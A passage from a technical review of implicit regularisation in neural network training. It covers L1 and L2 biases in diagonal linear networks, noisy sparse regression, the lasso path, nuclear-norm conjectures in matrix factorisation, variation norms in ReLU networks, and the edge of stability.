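If μ is large, the network is in the lazy regime and training favours a small L2 norm. At intermediate values, training minimises the same penalty as with squared loss, but with μ in place of αᴰ. As μ approaches zero, the penalty approaches the L1 norm. The last two statements assume that the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes stay the same late in training. When they change, the path can deviate, and deeper networks may turn towards the solution for the power 2/D instead.

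The logarithm makes the limit very hard to reach. Moroshko and colleagues simulated a two-layer network on three training examples with three inputs each. Starting from α = 1, it came close to the L1 solution only when μ was about 0.001, which corresponds to a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. A loss of 0.00001 with the same α gives a μ of about 0.09. Starting from α = 100, even leaving the lazy regime required a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. With smaller initial weights or more layers, the loss did not have to be as low, but with ordinary initial weights and stopping times the solutions differed from both the L1 and the L2 limit.

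## When does a sparse solution predict better?

A diagonal linear network trained from small weights approaches the fitting solution with the smallest L1 norm. This solution predicts much better when only a few inputs matter and the labels contain little noise. With noisy labels, its error shrinks very slowly as the problem grows, and for some input distributions the solution with the smallest L2 norm predicts far better. Stopping training before the network fits the noise avoids most of the error that comes from fitting it.

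### How many examples does each solution need?

Consider linear regression with d inputs, only r of which affect the label. The inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and for now the labels have no noise. The squares of the true coefficients add up to 1, so a model that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 1.

The minimum-L2 solution has the same limitation as a kernel method. It lies in the space that the n training examples span, which captures on average only a fraction n/d of the true coefficients' squared length, where d is the number of input variables. The average error is therefore 1 − n/d of that squared length. With 10,000 input variables and 500 examples, this fraction is 0.95, whether one variable matters or all of them do.

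The minimum-L1 solution can recover the true coefficients exactly. A fitting solution minimises a penalty if the penalty's gradient there is a weighted sum of the training inputs. For the L1 norm, the gradient is +1 or −1 at each non-zero coefficient. At a zero coefficient the norm has a kink, so any value between −1 and 1 will do. The true coefficients are therefore the minimum-L1 solution if some weighted sum of the training inputs has the right sign and size 1 on the r relevant inputs and stays strictly between −1 and 1 on all the others. Whether such a sum exists depends on n:

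1. The smallest weights that produce the right values on the relevant inputs have a squared length of about r/n.
2. These weights have nothing to do with the irrelevant inputs. On each of those, the weighted sum is a random number of typical size √(r/n).
3. The largest of about d such numbers is roughly √(2 ln d) times the typical size.

The largest value stays below 1 once n exceeds about 2r ln d. Each additional irrelevant input is only one more chance for a coincidence, which is why d enters through its logarithm. With ten relevant inputs, the two formulas give:

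| Inputs (d) | Examples for exact recovery with L1 | Examples for an error of 0.025 with L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 140 | 975 |
| 10,000 | about 180 | 9,750 |
| 1,000,000 | about 280 | 975,000 |

Woodworth and colleagues simulated such a problem with slightly noisy labels (variance 0.01) and trained two-layer diagonal networks from different initialisation scales α. The test error fell as α decreased. For each number of examples, they looked for the largest α that brought the error down to 0.025. This α was extremely small when the number of examples was close to the minimum the L1 solution itself needs to succeed, but much larger with only slightly more examples.

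All these networks can express the same functions, so their test errors differ because training finds different solutions. In this model, the L1-like bias improves generalisation because the target was constructed to be sparse in the network's own coordinates. A rotation that mixed the inputs would remove the L1 solution's advantage but leave the L2 solution's test error unchanged.

### What happens when the solution has to fit noise?

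Now suppose each label contains random noise with variance σ². A solution that fits every label exactly must also fit the noise, and the resulting changes to its coefficients cause errors on new inputs.

The minimum-L2 solution spreads the noise over all d coefficients. The squares of the amounts this adds to the coefficients sum to about σ²n/(d − n), which is small when d is much larger than n. *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting* (Chatterji and Long, 2021) proves that the minimum-L1 solution never has more than n non-zero coefficients, so it can't spread the noise this way. Those few coefficients have to fit all the noise, so each fits a larger share. Choosing the n inputs that happen to match the noise best reduces the sum of squares only by a logarithmic factor.

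Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, calculated the resulting error for independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance. It is approximately

σ² ÷ ln(d/n)

With 400 examples and 20,000 inputs, this is 0.26σ², about 13 times the lower bound of σ²n/(d − n) for any interpolating solution. Halving the error with the same 400 examples would require a million inputs. If d grows like n², increasing the number of examples from a thousand to a million also only halves the error.

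The theorem requires the number of relevant inputs to be well below n, and d to grow somewhat faster than n but not exponentially fast. Within these limits the result partly favours L1, because the error goes to zero, contrary to what other researchers had conjectured. In simulations with 400 examples and one relevant input, the error followed the formula closely, even for two non-Gaussian input distributions.

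On inputs of equal variance, a sparse solution usually remains the better choice despite the noise. The total error of the minimum-L2 solution is about

(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n)

With 400 examples and 20,000 inputs, the L2 solution's error is 0.98 + 0.02σ². The L1 solution's error, 0.26σ², is lower until the noise variance is about four times the signal variance. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the noise. The L1 error rose as the noise increased, while the L2 error was high throughout. More data do not necessarily make the L2 solution accurate, because the second term of its error grows quickly as n approaches d. With the noise variance of 0.01 that Woodworth and colleagues used, its total error never falls below about 0.19 while n is smaller than d.

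### When a dense solution absorbs the noise harmlessly

The L2 solution can do much better if the inputs have unequal variances. Benign overfitting means that a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) characterises the input distributions for which this happens with the minimum-L2 solution. Roughly, the inputs may vary strongly in a few directions, but they must also have small, similar variances in very many others, and their total variance must not be too large.

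Chatterji and Long compare the two solutions in an example of this kind. Five inputs have variance 1 and determine the answer. The other inputs, about n² of them, are irrelevant and have variance 1/n². The minimum-L2 solution fits the signal mostly with the strong inputs, because using the weak ones would take much larger coefficients. It fits the noise with the weak inputs. Each training example has its own pattern across them, which the solution can use to correct the prediction for that example alone. A new example has a different pattern, on which the many small corrections almost cancel. Chatterji and Long call this a "foolish crowd", a play on the wisdom of crowds.

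If the signal and the noise both have variance 1, the excess error of the L2 solution (its error above the unavoidable noise) is at most of order 1/n. For the L1 solution, Chatterji and Long prove a lower bound proportional to

σ² ÷ ln²(3d/n)

which is of order 1/ln²n here. When n grows from a thousand to a million, the L2 bound falls by a factor of 1,000 and the L1 bound by a factor of about 3.5. The sparse solution therefore loses in the long run even though the target is sparse. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so they don't give the sample size at which the L2 solution overtakes it.

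The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with the two levels of variance, sufficiently more examples than strong inputs, and noise that is not negligible compared with the signal. The noise matters because without it the L1 solution would recover the target from few examples.

The bound is a special case of a more general one, proportional to σ²n ÷ (s ln²(3d/s)), that holds for every interpolating solution with at most s non-zero coefficients. This general bound weakens as s grows. Diagonal networks have coefficients of exactly zero only in the limit as α goes to zero, so the bound applies to them only in that limit. Chatterji and Long suggest studying these networks as a next step.

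### Would a weaker preference for sparsity be better?

A compromise between the two norms might keep enough of the sparse bias to find the signal while spreading the noise more widely. *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) proves that this works for Lp norms, which sum the p-th powers of the coefficients' absolute values and take the p-th root. The paper studies values of p between 1 and 2, with equal-variance Gaussian inputs, only one of which is relevant.

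When d = n², for example, the error for p = 1.1 falls roughly like n^(−0.7), so a thousand times more examples reduce it by a factor of more than 100, compared with a factor of two for p = 1. With p = 2 the error does not go to zero. Donhauser and colleagues found a similar advantage for classifiers that maximise the margin. Intermediate values of p also did better in experiments on synthetic and real data. The theorems require n and d to be sufficiently large and p not to be too close to 1.

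The penalty of a diagonal network with moderate α also lies between L1 and L2, but it is not an Lp norm, so these rates do not carry over directly. A penalty between L1 and L2 is also not always better than pure L1 on problems of limited size. In Matt and Stöger's noisy simulations, for example, the pure L1 solution was more accurate than two-layer networks. When noise is low, imperfect recovery of the signal can add more error than the concentration of noise.

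### Stopping before the network fits the noise

Training with any of these penalties need not fit the noise if it stops early. The lasso, the usual statistical method for noisy sparse regression, minimises the squared loss plus an L1 penalty of strength λ. This leaves some training error but keeps the coefficients smaller. With a suitable λ, the lasso's error is of order σ²r ln(d)/n, which is the best possible rate for sparse targets. For n = 400 examples, d = 20,000 inputs and r = 1 relevant input, this is about 0.025σ², ignoring constants. The L1 solution that fits the noise has about ten times that error.

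A diagonal network passes through approximately these solutions as it trains. In *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, Berthier (2026) proves this for the average of the coefficients over training so far, in the limit of small initial weights. Longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty.

The growth formula for the two-layer network shows why. A positive coefficient is about α² exp(4sᵢ), where sᵢ is the accumulated pull of the data on it. The coefficient stays negligible until sᵢ reaches a threshold of about ln(1/α²)/4. When α is tiny, sᵢ must then stay close to the threshold, because a small relative change in sᵢ would make the coefficient huge or negligible.

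After training for a time t, the accumulated pull is t times the average pull. For squared loss, the pull is a linear function of the coefficients, so the average pull equals the pull at the averaged coefficients. Let

λ = ln(1/α²) ÷ (4t)

At the averaged coefficients, the data then pull with strength λ on every active coefficient and with less than λ on every inactive one. These conditions define the lasso solution with penalty λ. The same holds for negative coefficients, with the signs reversed.

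Suppose there is a single input whose squared values add up to 1 over the training set, and the correct coefficient is 1. With α = 0.001, the coefficient stays near zero until t is about 3.5 and then quickly rises to 1. At t = 6.9, its average over time is 0.5. The penalty λ at that moment is also 0.5, so the lasso solution, 1 − λ, is 0.5 as well. But the network's current coefficient is already close to 1, so someone who stops training then and uses the current weights gets a coefficient that the penalty has not shrunk.

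The match with the lasso is exact when every coefficient of the lasso solution, divided by λ, moves in only one direction as λ decreases. A coefficient may shrink, but not proportionally faster than λ. The match is not exact when a coefficient grows and later returns to zero, as one did in the four-input example by Zhao and colleagues. Such a coefficient still contributes to the average, although the pull on it has dropped below λ. Berthier proves that the average is then an approximate lasso solution, with an error bound that depends on how far the path departs from the one-direction condition.

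The condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with four inputs and three examples. In every problem that Berthier plots, the lasso objective at the averaged coefficients was within 4% of its minimum, and the gap was about ten times smaller where the condition held.

Berthier's theorem makes no assumptions about how the data were generated, so by itself it does not imply anything about test error. Earlier work, which Berthier reviews, proved that early stopping lets diagonal networks reach the best possible error rates for noisy sparse regression, under assumptions that limit how similar the inputs are to each other. In those problems, a suitable stopping time plays the role of a suitable penalty.

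Early stopping is a good defence of the L1 bias but only a partial answer to the original puzzle. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted every training label and still generalised. A network that stops early doesn't fit every label, so its success can't explain why interpolation is harmless. But the error that interpolation adds is proportional to the noise variance, so the L1 account doesn't need early stopping when labels are nearly noiseless.

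### Scaling laws for nearly sparse targets

Real targets may have a few large coefficients and many small ones instead of exact zeros. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the error of a diagonal network falls with more data when the i-th largest coefficient has a typical size of i^(−γ), with γ above 1/2. The network is trained with weight decay, which becomes an L1 penalty on the products of weights, so its best solution is a lasso solution. Existing lasso theory then predicts each learned coefficient by adding random noise to the true value and moving the result towards zero by a fixed amount, or setting it to zero if its size is below that amount.

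The scaling law follows from counting the coefficients that stand out from the noise. With n examples, the noise in each estimate is about σ/√n. The coefficients that exceed it are roughly the first n^(1/(2γ)). The squares of the rest add up to an error of order

n^(−1 + 1/(2γ))

Four times as much data halves the error for γ = 1 and reduces it by a factor of almost three for γ = 2. Logarithmic factors make the decline somewhat slower, because the cut-off also has to exclude the largest of many chance values. With the best weight decay, this law holds until n reaches about d^(2γ), after which the error falls like d/n.

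If weight decay is very weak, the solution approaches the L1 solution that fits the noise. The error first follows the same law, but when n is of order (ln d)^((4γ − 1)/(2γ − 1)), the error from fitting the noise begins to dominate. For γ = 1 and 10,000 inputs, this happens at around 800 examples if the constant is 1. Beyond that point, more data increase the error, which grows like 1/ln(d/n), the same form that Wang and colleagues found, and peaks when n is close to d. Well-chosen weight decay removes this rise.

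Defilippis and colleagues derive these laws from equations that are proved only when n and d grow in proportion and the penalty stays fixed. They assume the equations hold more widely, and simulations with 100 to 800 inputs agreed closely with them. The theory describes the best solution of the penalised problem, not how long gradient descent takes to find it.

The laws imply a large advantage over fixed features on these data. With a million inputs of equal variance, 10,000 examples, γ = 1 and noise of variance 1, an L2 method with fixed features captures about 1% of the target's variance on average. The lasso estimate captures more than 90%, even with the logarithmic factor included. Feature learning here consists of selecting inputs, which lets the error start falling while n is still much smaller than d.

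That comparison follows from the formulas, not an experiment, since Defilippis and colleagues discuss scaling laws for fixed features only as earlier work. It also assumes inputs of equal variance. As in other comparisons with kernel methods, the gap narrows when the inputs vary most along the relevant directions.

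## Does the L1 bias carry over to matrices and networks with nonlinear neurons?

The L1 bias carries over only in part. When a model multiplies weight matrices together, training from small initial weights tends to produce low-rank matrices, which is a form of sparsity. But it does not always minimise the nuclear norm, the matrix counterpart of the L1 norm. In networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, weight decay acts as an L1 penalty over neurons. Without weight decay, theorists have proved a similar bias only under strong assumptions.

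### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In matrix completion, a model predicts the missing entries of a table, such as users' film ratings, from the observed ones. Matrix factorisation writes the table as a product W = UV of two matrices of trainable weights, which is a two-layer network without nonlinearity. If U and V are large enough, W can be any matrix, so infinitely many matrices W fit the observed entries.

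The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so a low-rank matrix is sparse in its singular values. Its nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that as the initial weights shrink to zero, gradient flow reaches the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data.

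Their experiments supported this. On a data set of about 100,000 ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films, gradient descent on the factors ended with a nuclear norm of 8,876, close to the minimum of 8,391. Gradient descent on the entries of W ended at 20,912. The test errors were 0.26 for the factors, 0.29 for the minimum-norm solution and 1.00 for gradient descent on W. The researchers also tried a grid of up to 150,000 problems with 3 × 3 matrices. When the initial weights were small, most solutions had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm.

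They proved the conjecture for one special case. Each measurement of W is a weighted sum of its entries, and the weights form a measurement matrix. The proof covers symmetric measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result. Such matrices share a set of perpendicular axes. If W starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, training never rotates it away from these axes, and its size along each axis grows by multiplication, like a coefficient in a diagonal linear network. The nuclear-norm bias then arises in the same way as the L1 bias. Measurement matrices that pick out single entries generally do not commute, so the proof does not cover film ratings.

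*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) pointed out that when a model sees enough entries of a low-rank matrix, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm is also the one with the lowest rank. Experiments in that setting therefore can't distinguish a bias toward small nuclear norm from a bias toward low rank. In the paper's own experiments, a bias toward small nuclear norm did not explain the results in some settings where the two solutions differ.

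### A matrix completion problem in which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a problem that completely separates the two biases. The model has to fill in the top-left entry of a 2×2 matrix whose top-right and bottom-left entries are 1 and whose bottom-right entry is 0.

The effective rank in the table is a continuous version of the rank. It is 2 if the two singular values are equal and approaches 1 as one becomes much larger than the other.

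| Top-left entry | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The model would minimise the nuclear norm by filling in 0 for the missing entry, but it would minimise the effective rank by making that entry as large as possible. With random initial weights, training drives the entry towards large values about half the time.

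The reason is the determinant, which is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Every exact solution has a determinant of −1, because the bottom-right entry is 0 and the other two multiply to 1. Under gradient flow, if the layers start in balance, the determinant of W never changes sign. If it starts positive, training cannot reach an exact solution, but it can get ever closer to one. As the bottom-right entry shrinks towards 0, the top-left entry has to grow so that their product stays above the product of the other two, which is close to 1. When the bottom-right entry is 0.01, the top-left entry must be about 100 or more. As the loss goes to zero, the top-left entry goes to infinity, and so does every matrix norm, while the effective rank falls to 1.

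Random weights with symmetric distributions give a positive determinant with probability one half, and a smaller initialisation scale doesn't change this probability because it doesn't change the determinant's sign. The result holds for two or more layers, provided that the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss goes to zero for two layers that start from a small multiple of the identity, and observed the same in experiments with other settings.

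The effect also occurs when the observed entry is close to 0 but not exactly 0. If the bottom-right entry is 0.01 and the determinant starts positive, a solution that fits the data must have a top-left entry of at least 100, whereas the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has a top-left entry of 0.01. The effect weakens as the observed entry moves further from 0.

### Learning one direction at a time

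Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, proposed another description. They argue that training from very small weights follows a procedure called greedy low-rank learning, which works as follows for symmetric matrices W = UUᵀ:

1. Start with W close to zero and find the direction in which the errors on the observed entries pull hardest.
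2. Let W grow in that direction, and train it as a matrix of rank 1 until the loss stops falling.
3. If W does not yet minimise the loss, find the direction in which the remaining errors pull hardest, add a small component there, and continue training with rank 2.
4. Raise the rank by one at a time until W minimises the loss.

The stages are easiest to see when the model is trained on every entry of the matrix. If the true matrix has eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and W starts as α times the identity, the component for μᵢ stays near zero until about time ln(1/α)/(2μᵢ) and then rises quickly. If α is one millionth and the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, the first component appears at about time 3.5 and the second at about 6.9. Between those times, W is close to rank 1.

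Li and colleagues used this procedure to find a counterexample that meets the conjecture's formal requirements, including that training converges to a finite solution, which it does not do in the 2 × 2 problem with the observed 0. They used a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with three observed entries and their mirror images: 1 in row 1, column 3, and 100 in row 1, column 4 and in row 2, column 3. One solution has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, but gradient flow from very small weights reaches another with rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. The unobserved entry in row 2, column 4 is 1 in the first solution and 10,000 in the second.

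The theorem for the first stage requires one direction to have a strictly stronger pull than all others. If the resulting rank-1 matrix fits the data, training ends there. The results for later stages need further technical assumptions. In simulations with a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 and 30% of its entries observed, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely when the initial weights were smaller. Li and colleagues also proved that with three or more layers, at least the early part of training depends much less on the initialisation scale, so the low-rank bias is more likely to appear at practical scales.

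Diagonal linear networks also learn in stages, and with equal starting weights they end at the L1 solution. The greedy growth carries over to matrices, but the norm minimisation does not, because the directions are learned and can rotate during training, whereas a diagonal network's axes are fixed. The nuclear norm of the selected solution can be arbitrarily far above the minimum, which rules out explanations of generalisation that rely on guarantees for small nuclear norms, but not those that rely only on a preference for few components. The greedy procedure also need not find the lowest possible rank, because each stage builds on the previous one.

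### Weight decay is an L1 penalty over neurons

In a network with one hidden layer, a ReLU neuron contributes a × max(0, w · x) to the output, where w contains its input weights and a is its output weight. A bias can count as one more entry of w, with a constant input of 1. Doubling w and halving a leaves the contribution unchanged. Among all such rescalings, the lowest weight-decay penalty is |a| × ‖w‖, as it is for a single product of two weights, and it occurs when |a| equals ‖w‖, the length of w.

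If every neuron is rescaled so that w has length 1, the network's smallest weight-decay penalty is the sum of the absolute output weights, an L1 norm over neurons. The variation norm is the smallest such sum that gives the same function. So training with weight decay penalises the variation norm, if it finds the minimum of its objective.

With n training examples, some minimiser has at most n active neurons. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, derives this from Carathéodory's theorem. Each neuron's outputs on the training examples form a list of n numbers, so if more than n neurons are active, some combination of changes to their output weights leaves all n predictions the same. Either these changes or their reverse can be scaled up until one weight reaches zero, without increasing the sum of the absolute weights. Repeating this step removes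 neurons until at most n are left.

For example, suppose there are two training examples and three active neurons:

| Neuron | Outputs on the two examples | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1 | 2.67 |

Both sets of weights give predictions of 1.6 and 2.6. The first uses three neurons and has a total weight of 4, while the second uses two and has a total weight of 3.67.

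This is how the L1 account explains why extra width need not hurt. With 1,000 training examples, a network of 1,000 neurons can already achieve the smallest possible penalised loss, so any function that minimises that loss for the smaller network also minimises it for a network of a million neurons.

The size of the norm matters more for good predictions than the limit on active neurons, which is not enough because 1,000 neurons can also fit 1,000 random labels. For all functions with a variation norm of at most δ, Bach bounds the largest expected difference between training and test loss by a constant times δ/√n, whatever the number of neurons. The constant depends on the size of the inputs and the slope of the loss.

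A network that fits random labels has a large generalisation gap, so this bound implies that its variation norm must grow at least in proportion to √n. The same architecture can still generalise well on true labels if fitting them takes a much smaller norm.

### Why only the variation norm adapts to a few directions

Bach compares the variation norm with the norm of a related kernel method. Imagine one neuron for every possible direction v, with output weight p(v). Both norms look for the cheapest weights that produce a given function:

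- The variation norm minimises the average of |p(v)| over all directions.
- The kernel norm minimises the square root of the average of p(v)².

The kernel norm describes a very wide network that keeps its random hidden weights fixed and trains only the output weights with an L2 penalty.

Suppose a function needs a total weight of 1, spread evenly over a fraction ε of all directions. Then p is 1/ε on those directions and 0 elsewhere. The average of |p| is 1 however small ε is, but the root mean square of p is 1/√ε. If one direction in a million matters, the root mean square is 1,000 times the average. A single normalised neuron is the extreme case, with a variation norm of at most 1 and, in general, an infinite kernel norm.

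A single-index function g(u · x) needs only neurons that point along u or against it, with various biases. When there are many inputs, these are a tiny fraction of all possible neurons, but the variation norm does not depend on how rare they are. If g has two bounded derivatives, the variation norm is finite and does not grow with the number of inputs, as long as the range of u · x stays fixed. The kernel norm is finite only for much smoother functions. With 100 inputs, some functions of a single direction have 51 bounded derivatives and still have an infinite kernel norm.

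For a function that depends on s directions among d inputs, Bach's error bound for the variation norm falls roughly like n^(−1/(s+3)), where n is the number of examples. The corresponding bound for the kernel norm falls roughly like n^(−1/(d+3)), even if the function depends on few directions. If the function depends on one direction among 100 inputs, halving the variation-norm bound takes 16 times as many examples, while halving the kernel-norm bound takes about 10³¹ times as many. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that kernels do this badly, but the lower bounds on multi-index targets also suggest that kernels do worse.

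The variation norm that weight decay produces favours functions that depend on few directions in input space, but not specifically on few inputs, because the penalty within each neuron is still an L2 penalty. Bach also shows that with an L1 penalty on the input weights, functions that depend on only a few inputs can be learned even when there are far more inputs than examples, because the number of inputs affects his generalisation bound mainly through its logarithm.

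These results concern the minimiser, which can be hard to find. Choosing the best neuron to add to a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Bach did not find an efficient algorithm that keeps the guarantees. *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation* (2024), which combines neural networks with kernel methods, also relies on explicit regularisation.

### Sparsity can depend on penalising the biases

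Whether the minimiser has to be sparse can depend on whether the penalty includes the network's bias terms. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) studies ReLU networks with a single input x. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

A neuron a × max(0, wx + b) has a kink at x = −b/w, where it changes the slope of the function by |aw|. If weight decay excludes the bias b, the penalty for the kink is this change in slope. If it includes the bias, the penalty is the change in slope times √(1 + x²), where x is the position of the kink.

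Consider the training points (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2). The slope has to rise from 0 to 1 between the second and third points. Two of the functions that fit are:

| Function | Cost without bias penalty | Cost with bias penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One kink at x = 2 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Half the change at x = 1 and half at x = 3 | 1 | 2.29 |

Without the bias penalty, the two functions have the same norm, and so does any function that bends gradually between x = 1 and x = 3. With the penalty, the single kink has the smallest norm, because √(1 + x²) curves upwards, so spreading the change in slope around x = 2 increases the norm. Boursier and Flammarion proved that for data with one input, penalising the biases makes the smallest-norm fitting function unique and sparse in its number of kinks. Without this penalty, some minimisers are not sparse, so an L1 penalty over neurons always allows a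 sparse minimiser but does not always rule out non-sparse ones.

### What gradient descent does without weight decay

The strongest result for gradient descent alone concerns classification. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained with the logistic loss. They proved that when both layers are trained and training converges in direction, the network converges to the classifier with the largest margin for the variation norm. When only the output layer is trained, it instead reaches the largest margin for the kernel norm. The L1-like variation norm therefore applies only when the hidden weights can change, which connects feature learning to an L1 bias.

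As in diagonal linear networks, each neuron's contribution grows at a rate proportional to its current size. The neurons whose directions help most with the examples the network classifies least confidently therefore outgrow the rest.

The theorem requires the initial neurons to cover every direction, which takes infinite width. It also assumes convergence, which nobody had proved in this setting. The activation function must be differentiable, which rules out the ReLU but allows its square, although ordinary ReLU networks behaved much as the theory describes in Chizat and Bach's experiments. The theorem does not give a training time, and even diagonal networks can need extremely long training to approach the corresponding limit.

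With squared loss, even one ReLU neuron is difficult to describe. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, trained a neuron that predicts max(0, w · x) on three examples:

| Inputs | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, g, g) | 0 |

For every positive g, the weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples whenever s is at most 1. The solution with the smallest L2 norm has s = 0. Gradient flow started from zero instead reaches s ≈ −0.04 when g = 1, s ≈ −0.11 when g = 2 and s ≈ −0.21 when g = 5.

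The difference arises early in training. At first, the second weight rises, so the neuron is active on the third example and its prediction there is too high. Correcting this error pushes the third weight below zero. Later the second weight falls, the neuron becomes inactive on the third example, and the third weight stops changing. The final weights therefore depend on an example that has no influence at the end of training.

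A penalty that depended only on the weights would have to be the same for all three results. Vardi and Shamir extended this argument to prove that any such penalty must be the same for all non-zero weights, so it cannot favour some of them over others. The L2 norm still gives an approximate description, because the L2 norm of the trained weights is at most twice the smallest that fits the data.

For a network with one hidden neuron, input weights w and a trainable output weight a, balance is provably the only implicit bias that a function of the parameters can describe exactly. Gradient flow keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant, so if both layers start with tiny weights, their norms end up almost equal. Balance minimises the weight-decay penalty for whatever function the network computes, but it does not favour one function over another, so it is not a preference for small norms or sparsity.

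Wider networks include these small ones as special cases, so no exact penalty for ReLU networks with squared loss can express a general preference for sparsity. This does not contradict Chizat and Bach, who used a different loss, infinite width and unlimited training time. It also does not rule out penalties that hold approximately or depend on the training data, which Vardi and Shamir suggest as alternatives.

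### A thousand neurons that share a few directions

Training can reduce the number of distinct neurons even if no simple norm describes its bias. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) studied infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss, weight decay and noisy stochastic gradient descent, which adds random noise to every step. They proved that, in the limit where this noise vanishes, the input weights and biases end up along a finite number of directions. The researchers call this effective width collapse, because neurons that share a direction act as one.

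The directions depend on which training examples activate each neuron. The errors push the weights of all neurons that are active on the same examples in the same direction, and weight decay shrinks any part of those weights that doesn't point that way. This leaves about one direction for each possible group of active examples. If a flat boundary can split the training inputs into two sets in P ways, there are 2P such groups, because either side can be active. The group with no active examples contributes no direction, so there are at most 2P − 1 directions.

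In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on nine examples with two inputs each. The neurons whose weights had not shrunk almost to zero formed a few clusters, and directions within each cluster differed by at most 0.045 degrees. For nine points in general position, P is 37 and the bound is 73. The run used both weight decay and small initial weights, so it does not show how much each contributed to the collapse.

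The bound is too loose to explain generalisation. It does not depend on the network's width, but it grows quickly with the amount of data. With 1,000 examples and ten inputs in general position, it allows more than 10²³ directions, whereas 1,000 neurons are enough for a minimiser of the variation norm, by Bach's argument. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the effective width would not be sufficient, and they consider a separate bound on the slope of the learned function more promising.

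Their theorem requires weight decay, though of any positive strength, so it does not establish a purely implicit bias. But it holds for a broad class of starting weights and any training set of distinct inputs. Earlier proofs that training causes such a collapse mostly relied on restrictive assumptions about the data. In regression, for example, these included perpendicular inputs, labels produced by a single neuron or a training set of three points. The proofs also typically required small or balanced initial weights.

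### Deeper nonlinear networks

The variation-norm result of Chizat and Bach has no general counterpart for nonlinear networks with more than one hidden layer. Earlier work by Lyu and Li covers a broad class of networks, including deep ReLU networks without biases, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They showed that when such a network is trained with a logistic-type loss, its weights converge in direction to a stationary point of a margin-maximisation problem. The margin at that point may be far from the largest possible, and the network need not use few neurons.

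The evidence on rank is more encouraging but covers special cases. Razin and Cohen experimented with tensors (tables with more than two dimensions). Writing a tensor as a sum of products corresponds to a nonlinear network that multiplies the outputs of its neurons instead of applying ReLUs. Without any explicit penalty, gradient descent tended to find tensors of low rank, meaning sums of few products. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) also gives positive results for deep ReLU networks.

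Even if deep networks favour low rank, it is unclear whether each weight matrix, the hidden activity or the function as a whole should be low-rank. In linear matrix factorisation, the product of the weights is the learned function, so a low-rank product means a simple function. With nonlinear neurons between the layers, a network can have low-rank weight matrices and still compute a complicated function. Liang and colleagues leave extending their collapse theorem to deep networks and attention-based models as an open problem.

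## Does practical training still select the low-L1 solution?

Practical training breaks the assumptions of the L1 theorems in several ways, not all of which weaken the bias. In small image networks, training with large steps led to solutions with larger weight norms. In diagonal linear networks, the noise from small batches can strengthen the L1 bias, while unequal or pretrained starting weights can weaken it. Researchers have begun to estimate implicit penalties directly from trained networks, but they have not yet tested for an L1 penalty in networks trained without an explicit one.

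### Steps that are too large for sharp solutions

The theorems for gradient flow assume infinitely small steps, and Bartolomaeus and Rauhut extended them to finite steps below a bound. Larger steps reach the stability limit of gradient descent. Steps near a solution overshoot it and end up further away if its sharpness, the largest curvature of the training loss there, exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. For η = 0.01, the limit is a sharpness of 200.

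Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found in 2021 that when neural networks are trained, the sharpness often rises early on until it reaches 2/η, then hovers at or slightly above that value. This phase is called the edge of stability. During it, the loss goes up and down from step to step but falls on average. The weights do not diverge because the growing oscillations move them towards flatter regions.

From almost every starting point, gradient descent can therefore converge only to solutions with a sharpness of at most 2/η. If the solution with the smallest norm is sharper than that, training from these starting points cannot converge to it.

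### The norm rises as the sharpness falls

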